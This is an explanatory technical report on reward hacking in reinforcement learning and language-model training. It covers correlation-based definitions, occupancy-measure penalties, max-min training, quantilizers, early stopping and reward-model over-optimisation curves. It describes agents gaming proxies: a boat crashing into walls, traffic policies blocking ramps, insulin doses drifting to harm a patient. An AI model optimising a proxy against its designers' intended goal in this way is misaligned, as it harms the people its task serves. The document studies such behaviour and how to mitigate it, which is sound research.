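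Miller and colleagues stress that they have not proved that good incentives are computationally or statistically infeasible to design. Causal knowledge is obtainable, often by experiment. An institution can test whether a measure induces improvement by trying it on a random subset of people and checking the target separately. The Kenyan researchers did this by giving pupils exams that did not count towards the prizes.

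## Reward hacking defined as a correlation that fails

Miller and colleagues count a scoring rule as gaming whenever it brings no improvement in the target, even if the rule was never related to the target. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually have a narrower complaint, which they call reward hacking. They train a program on a reward that looks sensible and get behaviour that nobody wanted. In a short talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) gives the example of a boat-racing game in which the program collected points by repeatedly crashing into a wall instead of finishing laps. Laidlaw remarks that people tend to know reward hacking when they see it, but thinks the difficulty of defining it has held back work on preventing it.

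In *Correlated Proxies* (ICLR 2025), Laidlaw and colleagues identify two problems that a definition of reward hacking must solve. First, it must exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. Training a program on −V, the target with its sign reversed, will lower V, but few people would call that hacking. Second, it must specify how far the target must fall. A language model trained too hard on a learned reward ends up writing nonsense, which is a clear case. If it wrote mediocre answers instead, it would be hard to say whether it had hacked the reward.

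Earlier definitions did not solve these problems. Skalse and colleagues defined unhackable proxies, but these are too rare for reasonable proxies to be limited to them. Other researchers count a proxy as reasonable if it never differs from the target by more than a fixed amount, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that realistic proxies differ from the target by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. For example, if a car waits on a ramp indefinitely, commute time (the target) grows without limit while average speed (the proxy) stays high.

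### States, policies and occupancy measures

The definition applies to an agent that acts in a series of steps. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the two together determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. The policy's return under the target V is

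J(π, V) = (1 − γ) × E[ V(s₀, a₀) + γV(s₁, a₁) + γ²V(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the four simulations described below it is 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1, so a policy that earns 5 at every step has a return of 5.

A policy's occupancy measure, μ_π(s, a), is the share of its time it spends taking action a in state s, with each later step discounted by a further factor of γ. Suppose a car starts on a ramp, merges with probability one half at each step, and then stays on the highway. If γ is 0.9, the car spends 18% of its discounted time on the ramp, compared with 100% for a car that never merges.

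The return is the average reward over this distribution:

J(π, V) = Σ μ_π(s, a) × V(s, a)

If a step on the ramp is worth −1 and a step on the highway is worth 1, the car that merges has a return of 0.64 and the car that waits has a return of −1. Both cars face the same rewards for each state and action, and differ only in how long they spend in each state. So in this framework, optimisation can spoil a proxy only by changing where the policy spends its time. This includes the causal failures of the previous section. For example, people hardly ever held a match under the thermometer when it was a good guide to the room's temperature.

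### The two definitions

In Definition 4.1, Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy U r-correlated with the target V, relative to a reference policy π_ref, if their correlation coefficient r is above zero. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated over state-action pairs, with each pair weighted by its share of π_ref's occupancy measure.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this describes how people arrive at proxies. A designer who writes a reward by hand imagines typical behaviour and chooses a reward that suits it. A learned reward is fitted to judgements of an existing policy's behaviour. They prove that if a learned reward's average squared error over the reference distribution is at most a fraction ε of the target's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. The same argument gives a slightly better bound of √(1 − ε), so a reward model whose average squared error is 20% of the target's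 variance has a correlation of at least 0.89.

Definition 4.2 sets the threshold at the reference policy's own return. A policy π optimised for an r-correlated proxy is reward hacking if

J(π, V) < J(π_ref, V)

The proxy itself is hackable if this is true of some policy that achieves the highest possible proxy return.

*Correlated Proxies* uses one reference policy to define both a proxy and reward hacking. If V is the target, −V does not count as a proxy because its correlation with V is −1. Mediocre answers count as hacking only if the model wrote better ones before training.

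*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly. In the school example, x + y is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition but not under the correlation definition, because maximising x + y raises V from 1.2 to 2.83.

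### Where the reference policy never goes

The correlation limits how much the proxy and target can disagree about a particular state and action, but the limit depends on how often the reference policy produces them. Express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The average squared difference between them is then 2(1 − r). A pair that takes up a share p of the reference policy's time contributes p times its own squared difference to this average, so

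difference ≤ √( 2(1 − r) / p )

If r is 0.9, the proxy and target can differ by up to about 4.5 standard deviations at a state-action pair that takes up 1% of the reference policy's time. The limit rises to 45 for a pair that takes up one in 10,000 of its steps, and to 447 for one in a million. If the reference policy never produces the pair, there is no limit. In the invented population at the start of the report, the proxy and target differ in the one deviant case by about the maximum possible with a correlation of 0.98.

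This is a formal version of Garrabrant's extremal mechanism. An agent trained on the proxy seeks out behaviour that earns a high proxy reward, even if the reference policy rarely behaved that way. Some of the highest proxy rewards may come from behaviour for which the correlation gives almost no information about the target. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make the same point in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* by imagining an adversary who knows the proxy and r, and can choose any target compatible with both. The adversary can make the target reward as low as it likes at state-action pairs that the reference policy never produces.

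Laidlaw and colleagues explain hacking mainly in this way, but an agent can also do harm without leaving familiar territory. A small decision problem from one of their proofs, with r set to 0.9, has four states:

| State | Target | Proxy | Share of the reference policy's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 47.5% |
| B | −1 | −1 | 47.5% |
| C | +1 | −1 | 2.5% |
| D | −1 | +1 | 2.5% |

The agent starts in one of these states at random. It can move from C to D but can't leave any other state. The reference policy eventually moves from C to D, and a policy that maximises the proxy does so at once. If γ is 0.99, switching from the reference policy to this one raises the proxy return from 0 to about 0.05 and lowers the target return from 0 to about −0.05. This is reward hacking by Definition 4.2, although the reference policy also visits every state and takes every action involved.

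The high correlation comes from the difference between A and B, which the agent can't affect. Similarly, in the previous section's exam example, home background produced the correlation, but teachers could change only teaching and drilling. The loss here is small because C and D take up little of the reference policy's time. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the target's return. Measure the gain in each return over the reference policy in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

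gain in target ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's occupancy measure from the reference policy's. The target is certain to rise only if the proxy's gain is larger than the term subtracted from it.

### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether the definition fits known cases of reward hacking. They used a language model, a gridworld (a simple game on a grid of squares), and three simulations that Pan and colleagues had studied.

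| Environment | Target | Proxy | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | short commutes | average speed of all cars | imitates a standard model of human driving |
| Blood glucose | low health risk for a patient with type 1 diabetes | gives priority to saving money on insulin | imitates a conventional insulin controller |
| Pandemic | health, the economy and political cost | omits political cost | imitates a mixture of real and hand-written government strategies |
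| Language model | score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | score from a reward model with 70 million parameters | a model fine-tuned on example answers |
| Gridworld | number of tomato plants watered | the same, plus a reward for standing in a sprinkler | trained on the target, but takes a random action 10% of the time |

The proxy and target were positively correlated under the reference policy in all five environments. The next table gives the true reward for three policies in each environment. The figures for trained policies are medians of five runs. The last column shows the loss from training on the proxy divided by the gain from training on the target, both relative to the reference policy.

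| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the target | Loss relative to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 41 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 18 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 1.8 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | – | – |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | 1.3 |

In every environment, training on the proxy lowered the true reward below the reference policy's, and the loss was larger than the gain that training on the true reward would have produced. The size of the difference varied widely between environments. In traffic, training on the true reward would have raised it by 1,350 units over imitated human driving, while training on average speed lowered it by 55,100.

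The traffic policy blocked the on-ramps. This raised the average speed because cars already on the highway no longer had to let anyone merge, but the waiting drivers' commutes kept getting worse until the simulation ended.

In the glucose simulation, the agent sets a patient's insulin dose. Pan and colleagues had treated the cost of treatment as the target and health risk as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues instead made health the target and used a proxy that favoured cheap treatment. Either choice can satisfy Definition 4.1, because swapping the two rewards leaves their correlation, r, unchanged.

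Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the failure with a policy whose doses stayed close to the reference policy's. Because insulin costs money, the policy tended to give slightly less. The small reductions added up, and the patient's typical glucose levels ended far outside the healthy range. The policy trained without a constraint to keep its doses close to the reference policy's had a health penalty about eight times the reference policy's.

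The gridworld is the clearest example of the mechanism. The proxy equals the target everywhere except in the sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The sprinkler is at the end of a narrow passage, so an agent busy watering plants rarely goes there. But an agent trained on the proxy is rewarded for going there and staying.

These results show that the definition can fit familiar examples, but not how often a correlated proxy is hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues chose environments where researchers already expected hacking, and in the simulations they tuned the training settings partly to ensure it occurred. They included no proxy that turned out to be harmless. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine faulty rewards did no damage as models grew, and cases like those would have tested whether the definition also excludes harmless proxies.

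### Choosing the reference policy

Whether a policy counts as hacking depends on the reference policy it is compared with. The boat that crashes into walls is hacking relative to a competent driver because it earns less true reward, but it earns no less than a boat that steers at random and never finishes a lap. If finishing laps is all that matters, the random boat also gets the same true reward at every step, so σ_V is zero and the correlation is undefined. With a weak reference policy, the definition can therefore exclude one of the best-known examples of reward hacking.

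A very strong reference policy has the opposite effect. If the reference policy is optimal for the target, a proxy counts as hackable even when optimising it lowers the true reward by only 0.1%. A designer would be unlikely to put so small a loss in the same category as the blocked ramps.

Changing the reference policy also changes the correlation. If the reference drivers sometimes parked on ramps, the threshold would be lower, but average speed would correlate less well with short commutes. With enough parked cars, r might fall to zero or below. Average speed would then no longer qualify as a proxy, and maximising it would not count as reward hacking.

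Laidlaw says the reference policy represents the behaviour the reward came from, which might be what the designer had in mind or the policy that generated the training data. This interpretation works well for a language model, because developers have a starting model that they could release unchanged. It is less definite for a reward written by hand, because nobody can inspect the behaviour a designer imagined. In the gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues added the random actions to the reference policy themselves, to leave room for improvement.

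### Which rewards count as proxies

Any r above zero satisfies Definition 4.1. A proxy with an r of 0.1 qualifies, even though it accounts for only 1% of the target's variance. If you assigned rewards to states at random, about half of the results would have a small positive correlation with the target and would qualify too. The definition therefore excludes −V but allows many rewards that have nothing to do with V.

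Laidlaw and colleagues' framework partly allows for this, because r is a parameter. A reader can insist on a higher value, and the framework's lower bound requires the agent to stay closer to the reference policy when r is low. But designers seldom know r. Liu and colleagues point out that people often derive proxies from rules of thumb or from noisy, limited data, which leaves the exact correlation uncertain. Measuring it would require true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, and the designer adopted a proxy because true rewards were hard to obtain.

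The definition can also exclude a good proxy, because it compares rewards within a single step. Suppose a robot collects parcels and always delivers each one on the next step. The target is 1 when it delivers a parcel, the proxy is 1 when it collects one, and both are 0 otherwise. Every policy's target return is then γ times its proxy return, so optimising the proxy also optimises the target. But collection and delivery never occur in the same step. If the reference policy spends about 10% of its time on each and idles for the rest, r is about −0.11, so the collection reward does not count as a proxy under Definition 4.1.

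### Wasted gains

Definition 4.2 counts a policy as hacking only if its true reward is lower than the reference policy's, so a policy can miss most of the available gain without counting as hacking. In the pandemic simulation, the reference policy gets a true reward of −12.26, so a policy that gets −12 would not be hacking. Training on the true reward reached −2.65, so the policy at −12 would have captured less than 3% of the available gain.

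Laidlaw defends this by arguing that a policy trained on a proxy is unlikely to be exactly optimal for the target, and that getting reasonably close is probably fine. That is a good reason not to call every imperfect result hacking, but it doesn't apply to a policy that is only slightly better than the reference. A designer would need a separate measure to find out whether the training was worthwhile.

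### A target that is itself a model

The experimenters wrote down the targets for the four simulated environments, so they can compute the true reward exactly. Nobody can do this for the quality of an answer in English, so Laidlaw and colleagues follow earlier researchers in using a large reward model as the target and a much smaller one as the proxy. The large model is more robust, but it is still a learned reward, and they decided against training a policy on it because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too. The language-model result therefore shows only that the small model's score is a hackable proxy for the large model's score, not what people would think of the answers.

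Another of their checks suggests that this matters. They also had GPT-4o mini compare the reference model's answers with those of language models trained with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In one of the five runs with the best KL penalty, GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's answers only 12% of the time, and Laidlaw and colleagues describe that run as reward hacking. But the large reward model's scores for the five runs had a median of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so none of them can have been much below 16. The reference model's score was 16.37. If both sets of figures describe the same runs, the large reward model gave the answers in that run a score close to the reference model's, although GPT-4o mini rarely preferred them. At least one of the two judges is then a poor guide to quality in that run, and an experimenter using only the large reward model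 would have seen little sign of trouble.

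## Limiting optimisation to keep the correlation intact

A correlation gives little information about behaviour that the reference policy rarely produces, and unrestrained training often leads to such behaviour. Several methods therefore let training raise the proxy but limit how far the policy can move from familiar behaviour.

### Penalising unfamiliar states and actions

Laidlaw and colleagues call their method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO. It looks for the policy π that maximises

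J(π, U) − λ√χ²

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's occupancy measure from the reference policy's. Their lower bound on the target's return suggests setting λ to σ_U√(1 − r²), so a weaker correlation calls for a heavier penalty.

In a large environment nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly. ORPO estimates the divergence with a discriminator, a second neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Training repeats five steps:

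1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and record the states and actions each produces.
2. Train the discriminator to distinguish the two sets of records. For a given state and action, the output of a perfect discriminator is the logarithm of a ratio, namely the share of time the current policy spends there divided by the reference policy's share.
3. Average this ratio over the current policy's records and subtract one, which gives an estimate of χ².
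4. Reduce the reward for each recorded state and action by λ/√χ² times its ratio.
5. Update the policy on the reduced rewards with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Suppose λ is 0.4 and χ² is currently 4. The penalty then subtracts 0.2 from the reward for an action that the policy takes as often as the reference policy does, and 20 if it takes the action 100 times as often. A penalty of 20 will usually exceed the action's proxy reward.

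Such large penalties made training unstable enough to crash, so Laidlaw and colleagues capped them. The cap weakens the penalty for the rare behaviour that the penalty is meant to deter, but the results changed little when they made the cap ten times larger or smaller.

### Why limits on actions can fail

The usual penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback measures how much the trained policy's actions differ from the reference policy's in each state, but not which states the two policies reach as a result. The glucose policy described earlier could therefore stay close to the reference policy's doses and still endanger the patient.

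We can calculate the difference in the four-state problem from the previous section. The correlation there is 0.9, but moving from state C to state D raises the proxy and lowers the target. The reference policy makes this move with a probability of 1% at each step. If a new policy raises that probability to 2%, then with γ at 0.99, the share of time spent in D rises from 2.5% to 3.3%, the proxy return rises by 0.017, and the target return falls by 0.017.

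With λ at its recommended value of 0.44, a chi-squared penalty on actions lowers the new policy's score by only 0.006, so it still scores higher than the reference policy. The same penalty on the states visited lowers the score by 0.032, which puts the new policy below the reference.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that reformulating the action penalty does not solve this. Their theorem covers a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, and any increasing function of them. For every correlation between 0 and 1, there is some problem in which a policy scores higher than the reference policy on the penalised objective but has a lower true reward.

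Limiting the distribution of answers is the same as limiting the occupancy measure for a language model that gives one answer to each prompt, since its answer does not affect the next prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ once developers train models over long conversations or with tools, where one action changes the situation in which the model takes the next.

### Chi-squared and KL as penalties

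A designer also has to choose a divergence. KL uses only the logarithm of the ratio, while chi-squared uses the ratio itself, so chi-squared penalises outcomes that were rare under the reference policy far more heavily. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a model that has to explain why whales migrate. Under a KL penalty, a high enough proxy reward for nonsense can still outweigh the penalty.

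Chi-squared also limits the damage from heavy-tailed errors, which a KL penalty can fail to do. Suppose again that the proxy is the target plus an error X. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also underlies Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound, gives

change in the average of X ≤ σ_X × √χ²

If χ² is at most 0.25, the average error can rise by at most half a standard deviation, so the target rises by at least the proxy's gain minus that amount. This holds for any error with a finite variance, including the inverse-cube errors that eventually ruined selection in the earlier examples. If the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, the inequality doesn't limit how much the average error can rise.

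### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tried each kind of limit at several strengths. The table gives the median true reward of five runs, using the better divergence at its best strength.

| Environment | Reference policy | Limit on actions | Limit on occupancy | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
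| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.94 | equivalent | – |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Limits on occupancy raised the true reward above the reference policy's in all four simulations. They achieved 84% of the gain made by a policy trained on the target in the traffic simulation, 86% in the glucose simulation, and only 21% in the pandemic simulation.

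Limits on actions did nearly as well in traffic but brought no real improvement in the pandemic simulation, where the difference of 0.06 is no larger than the variation between runs. They failed in the glucose simulation, where Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 combinations of divergence and strength, and the median run was worse than the reference policy in every one.

The gridworld result looks better than the result of training on the target itself, so training on the target evidently did not find the best policy. Few designers have a reference as good as the one used here, which was a policy trained on the target, with some random actions added. A policy could improve on it simply by behaving less randomly.

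The evidence for using chi-squared rather than KL divergence is less consistent than the evidence for limiting occupancy rather than actions. Among the occupancy limits, chi-squared was far better in the gridworld (9.17 against 7.07) and slightly better in traffic and glucose, but KL was better in the pandemic simulation.

For the language model, chi-squared's main advantage was that its strength needed less careful tuning. It beat the reference model across a 100-fold range of strengths, while KL did so across only about a threefold range. The chi-squared models avoided the collapse seen in one KL run, but they improved only slightly on the reference model, with GPT-4o mini preferring their answers between 52% and 54% of the time.

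### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The best strength in each environment was the one that gave the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a real designer cannot choose it that way. Laidlaw and colleagues' full results show how much the choice matters. The next table gives their results for chi-squared limits on states and actions together, with λ as a multiple of the proxy's standard deviation.

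| λ / σ_U | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 | 7.99 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| 0.05 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93.3 | 9.04 |
| 0.01 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164.0 | 0.53 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

A ratio of 0.2 was the best or close to it everywhere except in the pandemic simulation, where it did no harm. But finding this out required seeing the true rewards, and the formula recommends a penalty this light only if r is about 0.98. In the traffic simulation, a penalty a quarter as strong led to almost as much damage as training with no penalty.

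A designer who knew nothing about r might cautiously set the ratio to 1, the formula's limit as r approaches zero. That would have improved on the reference policy in the traffic and gridworld environments and made no real difference in the pandemic simulation, but it did worse than the reference policy in the glucose environment. In theory, a heavier penalty should keep the policy closer to the reference, but the theory assumes exact divergences and complete optimisation, and both are approximate in practice.

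### Training for the worst compatible target

A designer who knows only the proxy and r cannot tell which of many possible targets is the true one. Liu and colleagues therefore use a method they call max-min, which trains a policy to do as well as possible on the worst of these targets. For each policy, the adversary described in the previous section picks the worst target with correlation r.

The adversary's choice is given exactly by r times the proxy, minus a penalty on whatever the policy does more often than the reference, except where the proxy itself accounts for the change. If the automated cars block ramps far more often than human drivers do, the worst-case target penalises blocking ramps heavily.

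Let g be the policy's gain in proxy return over the reference, in standard deviations. The policy's worst-case gain in the target is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

in standard deviations of the target. ORPO's objective in the same units is g − √(1 − r²) × √χ². The main difference is that max-min subtracts g² from the divergence, so it does not penalise the movement that was necessary to raise the proxy.

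For a given r, the two expressions are positive for exactly the same policies, so max-min cannot certify an improvement that ORPO's objective does not. But it can rank the certified policies differently. Suppose r is 0.6, one policy has g = 1 and χ² = 1.2, and another has g = 0.5 and χ² = 0.25. ORPO's objective scores the first slightly higher, at 0.12 to 0.10. Max-min scores the second higher, at 0.30 to 0.24, because all of that policy's movement raises the proxy.

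The worst target in such a large set may be one that no designer would have in mind. In a second version of the method, Liu and colleagues allow only targets that are weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. In traffic, for example, the features are speed, acceleration and the gaps between vehicles. The designer can then see from the adversary's weights which features the policy neglects or exploits. This version did best when the designer had listed the right features. When the true reward contained others, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions, its performance fell, while the general version's performance hardly dropped.

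To choose r, Liu and colleagues trained policies with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values were 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both the gridworld and the language model. This procedure has an advantage over the way Laidlaw and colleagues chose λ because it does not use the true reward, but it does not measure the correlation. A higher r gives the adversary less freedom, so the same policy has a higher worst-case return. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when r is unknown, it is unclear which worst case matters.

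They also found a fault in ORPO as Laidlaw and colleagues had implemented it. The discriminator received only a few updates in each round, so it underestimated how unusual some behaviour was, and the trained policies still visited states that the reference never reached. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case return. But accurate estimates need a lot of data. The part of Liu and colleagues' error bound that depends on sample size is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that part takes 16 times as many samples.

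Both versions of max-min had better worst-case returns than ORPO, even when ORPO used the better discriminator. This is unsurprising, because they maximise worst-case return. Liu and colleagues describe their policies only as competitive on true reward. In a broader test in the traffic and pandemic simulations, they drew 1,000 possible targets at each of several correlations. The general version had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, but the methods' averages converged as r fell, since a better objective cannot supply information about the target that the proxy lacks.

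### Quantilizers

Quantilizers limit optimisation without estimating a correlation. Jessica Taylor proposed them in 2016, and Laidlaw and colleagues mention them as an alternative. The designer chooses a trusted distribution of actions or plans and a fraction q. The quantilizer ranks the options by proxy value and picks one at random from the top q of the distribution.

No option can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

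expected cost ≤ (expected cost under the trusted distribution) / q

If trusted plans block a ramp once in 100,000 cases, a quantilizer with q = 1% will do so at most once in 1,000. The bound does not depend on the variance of the harm, so it applies to some errors that are too heavy-tailed for the chi-squared inequality.

In the invented population from the start of the report, one deviant case in 1,000 has a proxy of +3 and a target of −3.

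| q | Chance of picking the deviant case | Average proxy | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3.00 | −3.00 |

The deviant case is worth 4 less than a good one, so its expected loss under the trusted distribution is 0.004. At q = 10% the bound allows a loss of 0.04, and the quantilizer loses exactly that much relative to a target of 1. It reaches the bound because the proxy ranks the worst case first.

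The designer has to choose q based on how much expected harm is tolerable, and the bound is useful only if plans drawn from the trusted distribution rarely cause serious harm. If 1% of those plans are disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 1% might choose only disastrous plans.

Limiting each action separately is risky because the increases in probability multiply. A quantilizer that picks from the top half of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it is under the base distribution. To keep the bound at 1/q, where q is the fraction it picks from, the quantilizer has to rank whole plans.

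### Stopping before the target could fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) limit how long optimisation continues. They treat each policy's occupancy measure as a point in space. The return is a weighted sum of the occupancies, so each reward corresponds to a direction in which its return rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the target's is θ.

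As long as the angle θ between the proxy and the target is below 90° and no constraint is in the way, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the target. Eventually the policy reaches the edge of what is possible. For example, it may already spend as much time as it can in some state. The proxy can then rise further only if the policy turns and moves along the edge, turning again at each new edge it reaches. After a turn, the target may start to fall.

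The designer does not know the target's direction but supplies an upper limit on θ, the angle between that direction and the proxy's. If the policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, no target within θ of the proxy can fall as long as φ + θ is below 90°. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so training should stop when this rate falls below sin θ times its unconstrained maximum. If θ is 30°, the threshold is half that maximum. Under steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the rate never rises again after falling.

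The same geometry applies to the school that optimises arithmetic alone. The angle is 72°, so the threshold is 95% of the initial rate. Arithmetic rises at the full rate until it has to displace reading, when the rate drops to 30% of its initial value. The rule stops the optimisation there, with V at its peak of 1.85. If the designer had wrongly assumed the angle was at most 10°, the school would have kept cutting reading until V fell to 1.51.

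Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small gridworlds, randomly generated decision problems and tree-shaped ones. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, and never fell with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops when any compatible target might fall, even if most of them would keep rising.

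An upper limit on θ is also harder to get from past data than r, because r weights each state and action by how often the reference policy produces it and θ does not. A proxy can have a correlation of 0.98 with the target and still point away from it overall if the two differ widely on behaviour that nobody has tried. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the way a reward was learned, or by having experts judge the true reward directly, but a designer whose only evidence is a past correlation can do neither.

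### The price of staying close

All these methods restrict unfamiliar behaviour, whether it is good or bad. If automated cars coordinated their merging in a way no human drivers could, that would be as unfamiliar as blocking the ramps. A policy that does something the reference policy never does has infinite chi-squared divergence from it, and a quantilizer can never choose that behaviour. Early stopping allows new behaviour, but only while every compatible target would improve.

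This probably explains part of the result in the pandemic simulation. The policy trained on the true reward did far better than any of the limited policies, and some of its advantage may have come from measures that the reference policy hardly ever took.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there are problems where their bound guarantees improvement for none of the policies. This is true even though some policy in these problems improves both the proxy and the target using only states and actions that the reference policy already produces.

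The methods also depend on having a good reference policy. Their guarantees are relative to the reference, so a policy that improves slightly on a dangerous reference may still be dangerous. If the reference is close to optimal, Laidlaw and colleagues show that a policy their bound certifies is close to optimal too, but then there is little left to gain. ORPO and max-min also need a reference that someone can run and record, so a designer who has only imagined typical behaviour would first have to build a policy that behaves that way.

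Instead of giving up the unfamiliar gains, a designer can find out more about the target. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule to decide when to do this. Training would pause when the proxy can no longer show whether the target is rising, and the designer would pay for expert judgements before training resumed.

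## Learned reward models and automated tests as correlates

A learned reward model is a correlated proxy because the only evidence that it tracks quality is its agreement with human judgements on familiar outputs. Developers collect these judgements by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. The reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. Training the language model (the policy) to earn high scores then changes which answers the reward model has to score.

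*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of judgements in which the longer answer is always preferred. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy learns to write answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them. More judgements of the same kind would not help, because if length and quality always rise together in the judged pairs, a reward model that scores only length fits them as well as one that scores quality.

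### Over-optimisation curves

Tracking the target throughout training would take far more human judgements than most experimenters can afford. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the target. They had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90% of the comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning.

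With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each curve, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: V = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: V = d(a − b × ln d)

V is zero at the start. The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how fast the gain erodes. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

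The formulas imply where the gain peaks and where it disappears.

| Method | d at the peak | Gain at the peak | d where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | a/(2b) | a²/(4b) | a/b |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(a/b − 1) | b × e^(a/b − 1) | e^(a/b) |

With best-of-n selection, the target falls back to its starting level at twice the distance at which it peaks, which is four times the KL divergence. If the target peaks at a divergence of 4, or about 150 draws, it falls below its starting level only after a divergence of 16, or about 24 million draws. Best-of-n selection with a reward model that follows this curve is therefore much more likely to waste effort than to cause harm.

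Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further than best-of-n can. In a 2022 post on measuring Goodhart's law, OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach a divergence of about 10 before the target began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence. If the formula holds beyond the peak, the gain in the target would fall to zero at a divergence of about 74.

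Larger reward models allowed more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for all sizes, but b fell as the reward model grew. If a is 1, for example, lowering b from 1/2 to 1/3 raises the peak gain from 1.4 to 2.5 and moves the peak to 2.7 times the distance. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller policy because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

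A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the curves, because selection would then produce a shortfall but never a decline. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the extremal mechanism, since the optimised policy writes answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. A natural remedy is to collect new judgements of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and retrain before each one, the formula becomes

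V = d(a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

and the peak moves k times as far out. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances add up, so it cannot hold for an arbitrarily large k.

The target here is itself a learned score, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, and it may share errors with the proxies. But the same curve shape has appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The target there was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

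### Small training error, large loss

Developers can measure a reward model's average error on answers like those in its training data, but a small error does not in general guarantee that a policy optimised on the model's score will come close to the best available policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites this result from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025).

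A small example shows how the guarantee fails, even with a KL penalty. If training maximises the score U minus β times the KL divergence, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference policy) × e^(U/β)

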